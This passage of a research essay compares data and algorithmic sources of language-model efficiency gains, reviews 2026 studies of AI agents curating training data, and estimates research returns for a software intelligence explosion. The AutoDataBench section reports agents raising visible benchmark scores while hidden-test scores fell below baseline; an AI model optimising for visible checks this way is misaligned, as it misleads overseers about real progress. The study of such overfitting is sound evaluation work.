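The method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. If those with the most compute also have the best methods and data, the fit can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Ho reports a critique by Parker Whitfill, who calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower than estimated.

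Newer estimates that Epoch AI collected have central values between 3× and 20× a year, with error bars from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual inventions. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. The multipliers were 1.17 for a newer activation function, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions, 1.87 for moving the normalization step, and 1.67 for using the AdamW optimizer instead of its simpler predecessor.

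At small scale, combining the changes gave a much smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. Four post-2017 changes together gave a gain of a factor of 1.33, compared with a predicted 3.55. All the tested changes together, including the step from LSTM to Transformer, gave a factor of 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7.

The missing gains could come from changes that are worth more at larger scales. In the scaling runs, the loss above its floor fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is compute. The Transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute.

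Developers also changed how they divide compute between model size and data. Under a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold larger budget meant a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction is worth almost nothing at 1e19 FLOP and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22, the budget they use for 2023. Their reconstruction at that budget is:

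| Change | Multiplier | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant multiplier | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Mixture of experts, whose multiplier of 2 comes from the literature, accounts for most of the last factor. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

The figure of 352 relies on extrapolating the LSTM's curve to roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the experiments used. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this extrapolation matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding fixed the loss measured at 1e16 FLOP. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

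In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes considers what would have happened if developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built larger models. Measured against an LSTM, efficiency would have kept rising every year without any new invention. Byrnes believes the 8-month doubling time is mostly an artifact of this kind. One commenter objected that the record after 2018 includes models of many sizes and dates, so a fit could in principle separate the effect of a model's date from that of its size, but acknowledged that compute and date rise together so closely that the estimate is very noisy in practice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such gains as weak evidence against extrapolating past progress.

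### Why these figures say little about data

Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on DataComp-LM, that better data gave a gain of at most 3x, and they leave it out of their totals because it is too uncertain. Their total of 3,360x falls short of the 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Data would then have played a minor part, accounting for 19% of the 22,000x on a log scale if it supplied that whole factor, and 11% if it supplied a factor of 3.

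But the experiments couldn't have detected a gain from data, because every model was trained on C4 and scored by its loss on C4. The 22,000 figure is also based on loss on fixed text, from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank. Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with predicting such text, and the filtering experiments support this. Strict filters often raised benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting good prose. The total that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain may therefore include little of the gains from data work.

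The study also only covers inventions up to 2023, so it excludes the largest jump in open datasets, which came in 2024 with DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu.

The unexplained factor of 6.5 depends on the exponent gap used, so it doesn't measure the effect of data or any other particular cause. It would be 45 with the smaller gap and would vanish with the larger one. An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930 and an unexplained factor of 3.2, so the revision doubled the part that data could explain without any new experiment on data. Gundlach and colleagues name data selection as one of several possible explanations, along with better tokenizers and many small inventions. They add that recent datasets such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect.

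### The argument for data

Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data drove most of the progress. Millidge starts from the claim that model design has changed too little to explain the gains. He notes that Llama 2 and Qwen3 have almost the same architecture and training setup but perform very differently. Ho makes a similar comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as he guesses, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture of experts and different forms of attention, but Ho finds it hard to see how such changes could produce a gain that large.

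This premise is weaker than it looks. The Chinchilla correction changed no component of the model, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain at a factor of 3.7. The factor of a million also depends on a yearly rate that Ho would not be surprised to find wrong by a factor of five.

The open corpora support the next premise, that training data changed a great deal over the same years. The argument also requires that better data saves a lot of compute. Controlled experiments support multipliers of about 2 to 5 for filtering and 1.5 to 3 for rewriting text that is already well filtered. Distillation can save far more, though partly because analysts usually don't count the teacher model's compute. Ho points out that some historical studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which is a problem for the whole argument. He isn't convinced that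 the numbers are consistent.

Spending on data is less direct evidence. Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Ho, and he thinks its competitor Scale AI is probably in a similar position. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that gross AI-training revenue at Handshake, another supplier, has risen from $550 million a year to nearly $1 billion. These firms hire lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to write or grade answers. Developers also pay for training environments, such as working copies of popular websites.

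Companies that spend such sums on data presumably consider it useful, but their spending doesn't show how large the gains are. A company that divides its budget well spends on data until another dollar there buys no more improvement than another dollar of compute. Its budget therefore helps estimate the value of the next dollar, but is little help in identifying the sources of past progress. Much of the money also buys data for use after pretraining, a stage that estimates such as Ho and colleagues' exclude.

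As his last piece of evidence, Ho says that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain this, but gains that depend on scale can't. Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits it with many of the gains of the past two years. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify as progress in data or in algorithms because, as one of Byrnes's commenters observed, its data would be useless without the training method.

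Together these premises make it likely that data was important, but they don't establish what share of progress was due to it. Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements. Ho concludes that both data and scale-dependent inventions played important roles.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes does offer numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training project, now reaches the same CORE score in three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

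| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software optimized for the hardware | 2.5 |

Only the hardware factor has a source, Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar rises 30% a year, and the rest of the split is a guess. Byrnes calls the split plausible at a glance, but he says he didn't check it in detail, and he has no experience training language models. His reason for a large data factor is sound, though. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose educational text suits the CORE tests of knowledge and reasoning.

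Under this guess, data accounts for 33% of the total gain on a log scale. Hardware and software optimizations lower the price of an operation without changing how many operations a model needs, so they don't belong in a compute multiplier. Without them, the gain is 40-fold, and data's share is 56%.

The four factors have to multiply to 600, so an error in one shifts the others. A commenter collected figures on the share of chip capacity that large training runs use, which range from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, less than a twofold change. If optimizations contributed a factor of only 1.5, and the hardware and algorithm factors stayed the same, the data factor would rise from 8 to 13.

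Anyone could test the guess by training the nanochat recipe on OpenWebText, the public recreation of GPT-2's training text. If the factor of 8 is right, matching GPT-2 with that data should cost about $600 instead of $73.

### What Amodei's multipliers include

Amodei has access to far better evidence than any of these writers. He says companies find multipliers of 1.2x, 2x and 10x. His team also estimated in 2020 that the gain was about 1.68x a year, and in 2025 he guessed that the rate had risen to about 4x a year.

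Amodei's account doesn't show how much of the progress is due to data, or make clear whether his multipliers include data. His examples are changes to the Transformer and ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. When he describes what DeepSeek did well, he mentions memory management and mixture of experts. Byrnes concludes from this wording that Amodei mostly means something other than data, but one of Byrnes's readers had taken it as obvious that the multipliers include data.

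Amodei also measures his multipliers in dollars. If engineers raise the share of a chip's capacity that a training run uses from 40% to 60%, the cost falls by a third and the multiplier is 1.5, but the run still takes the same number of operations. Byrnes suspects that some such gains only restore efficiency lost when a company moved to a larger cluster. A forecaster who multiplied these gains by the growth in chips would count the same progress twice.

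Finally, Amodei doesn't say how many multipliers of each size companies have found. Three of the rare tenfold ones would multiply to a factor of 1,000, and the share of progress due to data would then depend on whether those three came from data or architecture.

### Where the record and the experiments disagree

The table compares data's share of efficiency gains on a log scale. The first two rows use the upper limit of 3 for data and include Gundlach and colleagues' literature estimate for tokenizers. The third row leaves out hardware and software optimizations.

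| Source | Period | Measure | Data multiplier | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 1e15 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Loss | at most 3 | at most 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 1.3e22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Loss | at most 3 | at most 11% |
| Byrnes's guess | 2019–2026 | CORE | 8 | 56% |
| Recipe-by-corpus experiment | 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 12.0 | 65% |

The shares differ more than the underlying evidence does. The first two rows have the same data multiplier, but its share is less than half as large in the second because the Transformer's advantage has grown. Developers adopted the Transformer before 2019, so it is not part of the progress that the last two rows describe. If the count starts from the Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' other gains come to only 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10. A data multiplier of 3 would then be a third of the total, and one of 12 would be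 just over half.

According to both the historical record and the experiments, changes to the Transformer since 2019 have saved little compute in small models. The saving was a factor of 3.7 in the recipe-by-corpus experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller one. In both studies, the combined gains were well below the product of the separate gains. This is a reason to distrust any total that comes from multiplying guesses, including Byrnes's.

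The real disagreement is about large models. The recipe-by-corpus experiment left out the gain from the Chinchilla correction, which mattered in practice. The correction yields almost no gain at 1e19 FLOP, the largest scale in the experiment, which in any case used the best split between parameters and tokens for every recipe. Gundlach and colleagues left out data, which may have had scale-dependent gains of its own.

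The choice of measure explains part of the remaining difference. If better data mainly raises benchmark scores, historical estimates of progress should be higher when based on benchmarks than when based on loss. Most of the newer totals exceed Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year, but this is only weak support, because those totals also include some gains from post-training and one of them is about 3×.

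### What laboratories could disclose

Millidge predicts that a GPT-4-sized model trained on GPT-3's data, even if there were enough of it, would do much worse on every benchmark than the real GPT-4. No developer has released such a model, and he doubts that anyone has trained one. A laboratory could settle the question for its own models by training an old and a new recipe on an old and a new dataset, then reporting benchmark scores and loss on shared outside text. Training all four combinations at 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP would take about 4.4e24 FLOP, less than 1% of a frontier run of 5e26. Using three budgets would also show whether the gain from the recipe or the gain from the data grows with scale. The laboratory could publish the multipliers without releasing any data.

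A list of the changes adopted between two generations of models would be nearly as useful, if it gave each change's multiplier, the compute at which it was measured, and whether it came from data, the recipe or the hardware. The laboratory would also have to test all the data changes together and all the recipe changes together, since their separate gains can't simply be multiplied. It would need to report whether a larger model had written any of the training text and how much compute that model had used. Otherwise, compute saved by training on the larger model's text would be mistaken for progress in data.

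Much of the recent spending on data has gone to post-training. It needs a separate comparison, in which a developer keeps the reinforcement learning method fixed and changes only the problems and environments.

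## Experiments in which AI agents curate training data

In the historical record, people did the data work. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can write and run code over many steps, could do it instead. They gave an agent a pool of data and asked it to build a better training set.

### The loop of selecting, training and revising

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrowed the DataComp design, in which only the data can change. In each round, the agent inspects the pool, writes a program that selects examples, and submits the selection. Software checks the selection for copied test questions, trains the model from the same starting point each time, and returns the score on every benchmark. The agent then revises its program. A normal session lasted ten rounds. The agents ran this loop reliably, with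 fewer than 10 crashes in more than 500 rounds.

In the main task, the agent chose 10,000 examples from LLaVA-665K to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-665K is a collection of 665,000 mostly image-based conversations. ICONS and ARDS are published selection methods for this kind of data, and LESS is the gradient method that Yin and Rush tested. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. Each agent had three sessions.

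| Selection | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 28.8 |
| Random | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| ARDS | 10,000 | 33.2 |
| ICONS | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| LESS | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10,000 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10,000 | 33.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Random | 100,000 | 33.7 |
| Everything | 665,000 | 37.1 |

The agents roughly matched the human-designed methods. Some of their lead over random selection is luck, because Kang and colleagues report the best round of each session. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, which is 0.6 points above the random average. Claude Code beat that best random selection by 1.2 points. With three other combinations of model and data, the agent's lead over random selection was 0.4 points.

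Training on Claude Code's 10,000 examples worked as well as training on 100,000 random ones. Each run made one pass over the data, so the smaller set needed a tenth of the fine-tuning compute. But the agent's search took ten rounds of training on 10,000 examples, which cancelled the saving even before counting the benchmark tests and the agent's own computation. LESS also needs about ten times the compute of the final training run to select its data, and it scored almost the same as the agent.

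### Filtering images for pretraining

The agent had a clearer lead on DataComp-Small, where it filtered captioned images for training a CLIP model from scratch. CLIP models learn to match images with captions. The standard filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image, and keeps the top 30%. Average accuracy over 38 tasks was 13.4% with no filter, 14.7% with the standard filter and 16.6% with the filter that Claude Code developed using Opus 4.7. The agent's filter therefore raised accuracy about 2.5 times as much as the standard filter did.

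The standard filter dates from the original 2023 DataComp paper. The only other methods compared, DSIR and D4, were developed for text and did no better than leaving the pool unfiltered, so the result doesn't show that an agent can beat the best current image filters. Kang and colleagues also give no scores at other compute budgets, so a compute multiplier can't be calculated. Each round took about four hours on one H100 chip, half for training and half for testing. Ten rounds therefore took about 40 H100-hours to improve a model that trains in about two hours, which is worthwhile only if the filter also works for larger models or is reused in many later runs.

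### New ideas or known ones

With open instructions, the agents mostly adjusted their existing strategies. In one Claude Code session, the agent balanced the sources of the examples in the first round, then spent most later rounds changing each source's share, for instance by taking 2,250 examples from a source instead of 1,875. Across the Claude Code sessions, the agents tried a different type of strategy in only 27% of rounds and made shallow adjustments in 47%. Opus 4.7 assigned these labels, so a language model was partly evaluating its own work.

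Kang and colleagues then tried four kinds of extra guidance with Claude Code. Giving the agent an optional list of strategies and optional summaries of research papers broadened its plans but didn't raise its best score. Requiring it to justify every change with evidence made its reasoning more careful but lowered the average score to 32.9. Requiring it to adapt a published method in every round raised the average to 34.0 and the best session's score to 34.9. That best score is slightly above what ICONS achieved with 100,000 examples, though another session under the same rule reached only 32.6.

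The agent reached the score of 34.9 by combining two known ideas. It first measured the base model's loss on 50,000 examples and kept those with the highest loss, an approximation of a 2021 method called EL2N. Performance on some tests fell, and the agent suspected that the hardest examples included garbled ones. It later excluded the 5% with the highest loss on the answer text, which raised the score by more than a point. A competent researcher might have done the same, but the agent tried this approach only when the rules required it to abandon its first strategy.

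### How the scores rose over the rounds

Kang and colleagues publish round-by-round scores for six example sessions on the main task. The table shows the best score so far, including the score from the initial random selection.

| Session | Start | 1 round | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, open instructions | 32.5 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Claude Code, open instructions | 32.4 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
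| With a list of strategies | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| With paper summaries | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 33.3 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Must justify changes | 32.2 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.3 |
| Must adapt papers | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 |

The average gain over the starting score was 0.2 points after one round, 0.4 after two, 0.7 after four and 1.1 after eight. Each doubling of rounds added slightly more than the one before. These gains are a small-scale measure of the returns to research effort on data.

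However, a running best never falls, and it can rise even if the agent learns nothing. The average score of all the rounds is a better test of learning, and it rose from 32.5 in the first half of each session to 33.1 in the second. Over half of that rise came from the session in which the agent had to adapt papers, which was the best of its three. The session in which the agent had to justify its changes showed no rise. The agents probably learned from their results, but we can't tell how fast from six sessions chosen as examples.

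The average result kept improving in sessions of up to 50 rounds, without a clear plateau. When the agent had to adapt papers, the best score appeared within the first ten rounds, and further rounds mainly helped the weaker sessions catch up. In a variant of the task, the agent could also have another model rewrite the examples it chose. With the best rewriting model, the score was 34.1 after 10 rounds and 34.7 after 20, which was 1.5 and 2.1 points higher than the 32.6 from a fixed rewriting template.

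### Tests that the agent cannot see

An agent that reads its benchmark scores after every round can overfit to them, as human developers do when they choose filters by benchmark. The main study can't detect such overfitting because it scored agents on the same tests that guided them. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li et al., 2026) added hidden tests. It gave seven language models up to 20 rounds on each of three tasks, for 63 runs. In the first task, agents repaired deliberately corrupted examples of software tool use. In the second, they assembled training data for a search model. In the third, they wrote questions and answers to teach recent facts to a model trained only on text from before 1931. The hidden tests covered other tool-use questions, other search collections, and facts from before 1931.

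The agents' columns give the range of the seven models' average scores.

| Task | Visible: baseline | Visible: expert | Visible: agents | Hidden: baseline | Hidden: expert | Hidden: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8–82.0 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Search | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2–40.5 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2–30.2 |
| Recent facts | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4–60.6 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2–50.4 |

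On the search task, every agent raised the visible score but fell below the baseline on the hidden tests. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest visible score and the lowest hidden one. The expert's data improved both scores, so raising one did not require lowering the other.

The gains on the other two tasks are more convincing. For tool use, the agents came close to a reference that an expert made from the uncorrupted data, and part of their gain carried over to the hidden tests. For recent facts, they matched or beat the expert's data, though the expert used keyword rules and no language model.

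Scores rose between each run's first dataset and its best by an average of 8.1 points on tool use, 6.5 on search and 4.9 on recent facts. Runs with poor first datasets inflate these averages. On tool use, Kimi-3's best run started at 68.1, below the random baseline, and reached 82.5 by the sixth round. Qwen-3.8-Max's best run started at 81.5 and gained less than a point. Runs also took different numbers of rounds to reach their best score. GPT-5.6-Sol's best run on search peaked in round 19, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best run on recent facts never improved on its first dataset.

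### Rules found on small models

Agents need short experiments, so they usually search with models far smaller than the one a developer wants to train. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the data-selection rules found this way carry over to larger language models. An agent searched for rules that select about 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus that Nvidia had already curated. Each search had 200 steps, and every step trained four copies of a 125-million-parameter model for about ten minutes apiece. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.7 each ran two searches, one guided by loss and one by CORE, the DataComp-LM score.

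At 125 million parameters, the best rule for lowering loss reduced it by 0.1% compared with random selection. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, neither of the two winning rules from the six searches beat random selection on loss. The loss comparison favors random selection, because the test text also came from ClimbMix and any filter makes the training text less like it. On CORE, the better rule scored 27.3 and random selection 26.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

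Meng and colleagues emphasize that the agent beat human-designed methods, including DCLM's classifier, but that classifier was easy to beat because it did worse than random selection on this corpus. Almost all of the agents' rules used the familiar measurements of document length, repeated phrases and predictability. One of the two winning rules filled a third of its selection at random and the other filled half, which kept both selections close to the original corpus. The pool was already curated, so there may have been little left to gain from selection. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes a less restricted setup, in which agents search the Hugging Face website for new post-training data between rounds.

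### The same system on architectures and data

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a side-by-side test, using the same agent system to design architectures and to clean pretraining data. The architecture task was to improve DeltaNet, which replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism with one whose compute grows more slowly with text length. The data task was to write cleaning instructions for different categories of academic text in Nemotron-CC. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) reports a dataset of the same size and evidently describes the same experiment. It gives the number of rounds per category.

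| | Architecture | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of search | 1,773 | 30 per category |
| Test of each idea | Training a small model, plus a language model's rating | A language model's rating of 50 cleaned documents |
| Final models | 1.3B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
| Baseline score | 51.0 (DeltaNet) | 40.2 (uncleaned text) |
| Human-designed alternative | 51.4 (Mamba2) | 42.4 (DCLM) |
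| Agent's best result | 52.0 | 44.1 |

The data gain was 3.96 points and the architecture gain was 0.97, but they come from different benchmarks and models, so their ratio is weak evidence about compute. The architecture gain is the larger of the two when each is compared with a human-designed alternative. The best architecture's gain over its baseline was almost three times Mamba2's, while the cleaned data's gain was less than twice DCLM's.

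The data gain also comes mostly from four of the 18 tests (MMLU, a common-sense quiz and two medical exams), which account for 3.5 of the 3.96 points. The baseline model scored close to random guessing on all four, so the cleaned data may have made the model just barely able to answer multiple-choice questions. The HellaSwag score fell by three points.

Refining the cleaning strategies mattered more than having them. An inferior set gained only 1.0 point over uncleaned text, and the best set added another 2.9 points. The search for better strategies required no training runs, which suggests that some data research could proceed faster than the loop of training and testing allows. But the search relied on a language model to judge which text was good, and Li and colleagues found humans unreliable at judging this.

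In both tasks, the agents mostly worked with familiar ideas. Of the 105 architectures that beat DeltaNet in medium-sized tests, Xu and colleagues classify 6.6% as novel, about half as drawing on published papers, and the rest as drawing on the system's own earlier trials. The data agents converged on removing web-page debris, fixing formatting and protecting specialist content, which are all standard practice.

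None of these studies gives agents equal compute to improve the training data and the pretraining optimizer for the same model. Karpathy's nanochat project offers a rough comparison. Meng and colleagues report that switching nanochat's training text from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix cut training time by 27%, a multiplier of about 1.4 and more than most architecture changes achieved at that scale. But Nvidia's researchers had designed ClimbMix, and when agents tried to improve on it, the reduction in loss they achieved disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters.

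## Whether data research gives steeper or flatter returns than architecture and optimizer research

If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and forecasts then depend on how much efficiency the extra effort yields. Economists summarize this relationship in the returns parameter, r. Doubling cumulative research effort (all the work to date, not just this year's) multiplies compute efficiency by 2 to the power r. When r is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency. When r is 2, it quadruples efficiency, and when r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by only 41%. Over a longer period,

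r = log(growth in efficiency) / log(growth in cumulative effort)

For example, suppose a field's cumulative effort grows from 1,000 to 8,000 researcher-years, and the compute needed for a given result falls to a quarter of what it was. Effort has doubled three times and efficiency twice, so r is about 0.67.

### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, but the next doubling also takes more work. The table shows how many months each doubling takes in an invented example where a field starts with 1,000 researcher-years of past work and 1,000 automated researchers.

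| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 72 | 144 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

If r is 0.5, cumulative research effort must quadruple each time efficiency doubles, so progress slows if the workforce only doubles. If r is 2, cumulative effort must grow only 1.4 times, so the same doubling of the workforce speeds progress up. Forecasters call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion. It cannot continue forever, because physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

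The threshold applies to all software research together. A workforce that doubles can double the effort on both data and model recipes, so if the two gains multiply, their r values add. Two fields with an r of 0.6 each would together pass the threshold.

### Estimates for AI software as a whole

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and used earlier estimates of average yearly efficiency growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measured effort by the number of research staff instead. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4, which gives an r of 1.07. The efficiency figure mainly covers the compute needed to run a model, since that determines how many automated researchers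 a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Eth and Davidson.

| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
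| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none | 1–4 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range of r for language models lies entirely above 1. Their estimate relies on efficiency growing about threefold a year, as measured by loss on fixed text, which better training data improves only slightly. The papers they counted presumably include work on data, so the estimate may count the effort spent on data but miss much of the resulting gain, which would make r too low. Because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, raising that factor from three to ten would multiply r by 2.1, less than the several-fold increase Epoch AI thinks would follow from growth closer to tenfold.

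There are also reasons to think the estimates of r are too high. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the estimates cover years when training compute grew quickly. Some of the measured gain may have come from larger training runs, and research on a fixed stock of compute could not repeat that part. Chan and colleagues calculate that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, taken at face value, would make progress ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. That calculation uses a fit in which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic.

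Researchers also need compute for experiments, so Ho and Whitfill did a second calculation that counts both staff and compute. They used figures for OpenAI, where compute spending grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and staff by about 2.3. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. By this measure, research input grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. If automation multiplies researchers while compute for experiments stays fixed, only the input with the remaining third of the weight grows. This divides every estimate of r by three, so the 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63.

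That discount assumes that researchers can partly replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if researchers can easily replace compute, an r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. If researchers are a poor substitute for compute, progress accelerates only if it would also have done so with a constant human workforce. According to Ho and Whitfill, the evidence favors easy replacement if small experiments are informative, and very poor replacement if researchers must test ideas at frontier scale.

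Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the feedback loop more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think it is rising.

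### Applying the formula to data and recipes

None of these estimates separates data from model recipes. The recipe-by-corpus experiment measured efficiency gains of 12.0x for data and 3.7x for recipes between 2019 and 2025, but calculating r also requires knowing how much research effort grew. If cumulative effort on each grew tenfold, r is log 12.0 / log 10, or about 1.08, for data and log 3.7 / log 10, or about 0.57, for recipes. Other assumptions about effort growth give very different values.

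| Growth in effort on data | Growth in effort on recipes | r for data | r for recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| 79-fold | 10-fold | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 170-fold | 170-fold | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that effort on both kinds of research grew at Tadepalli's rate for research staff throughout the six years, which puts both values well below 1. Staff probably grew more slowly before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so this row is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess.

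If effort grew at the same rate in both fields, r is 1.9 times as high for data as for recipes, whatever that rate was. The two values of r are equal only if effort on data doubled 1.9 times for every doubling of effort on recipes. For instance, if recipe research grew 2.3-fold a year, data research would need to have grown 5-fold a year. If data research grew more slowly than that, it had steeper returns than recipe research, and if it grew faster, it had flatter returns.

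The efficiency gains are uncertain too. Choosing a different corpus at either end of the series could plausibly halve or double the 12.0x data gain. If effort grew tenfold, r for data would then be between 0.78 and 1.38. If the Muon optimizer doubles efficiency, as one commenter estimated, the recipe gain becomes 7.4x and its r becomes 0.87. The ranges for data and recipe overlap even if effort grew equally in both.

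The r values for data and recipes can't be added either, because the experiment's combined gain was about 15x. With tenfold effort on both, the combined r is 1.18, while the separate values add up to 1.65.

These multipliers also measure training compute, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run a model. At the compute-optimal split, training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters. A 12.0x training gain therefore allows a model with about 3.5 times fewer parameters, which takes about 3.5 times less compute to run. By this measure, r for data with tenfold effort is only 0.54. The same conversion would halve the value for recipes, but some recipe changes directly reduce the compute needed to run a model, and the experiment does not count that reduction.

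### What papers, staff and spending reveal about effort

Separate counts of papers on data and on architectures would be hard to interpret. Ho and Whitfill warn that paper counts miss ideas from neighboring fields. Residual connections, a standard part of language models, came largely from computer vision. Chan and colleagues note that such omissions bias r only if the missing work grew at a different rate from the counted work. That could easily be true of data research, since much of it happens inside companies that publish little about it. A paper count also gives a study with hundreds of training runs the same weight as one with a single run.

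Staff time would be a better measure. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories and weighted each by the staff time it takes. But Anthropic published only overall shares, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the time goes to data.

The largest developers now spend billions of dollars on data. For comparison, Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's 2024 budget at $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. But much of the data money goes to post-training, while the 12.0x gain comes from pretraining corpora, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless r. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns in the subject.

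Effort on data probably grew by the larger factor. By 2019, researchers had worked on network designs and optimizers for decades, so even a large increase afterwards was modest compared with the total. Work on data for language models started from a much smaller base. OpenWebText relied on Reddit votes to judge quality, and five years later Li and colleagues used 416 training runs to build DCLM-Baseline. If cumulative effort on data grew 100-fold while effort on recipes grew tenfold, r for data would be 0.54, slightly below the value for recipes. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the real difference was that large, so the larger gain from data is not yet evidence of a steeper return.

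### Curation

Different things limit curation, collection and generation, so arguments about future returns need to treat them separately. The main argument for steep returns to curation is Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many improvements in pretraining data by routine testing. DataComp-LM supports this, since its ranking of datasets with 1.4-billion-parameter models closely matched the ranking with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

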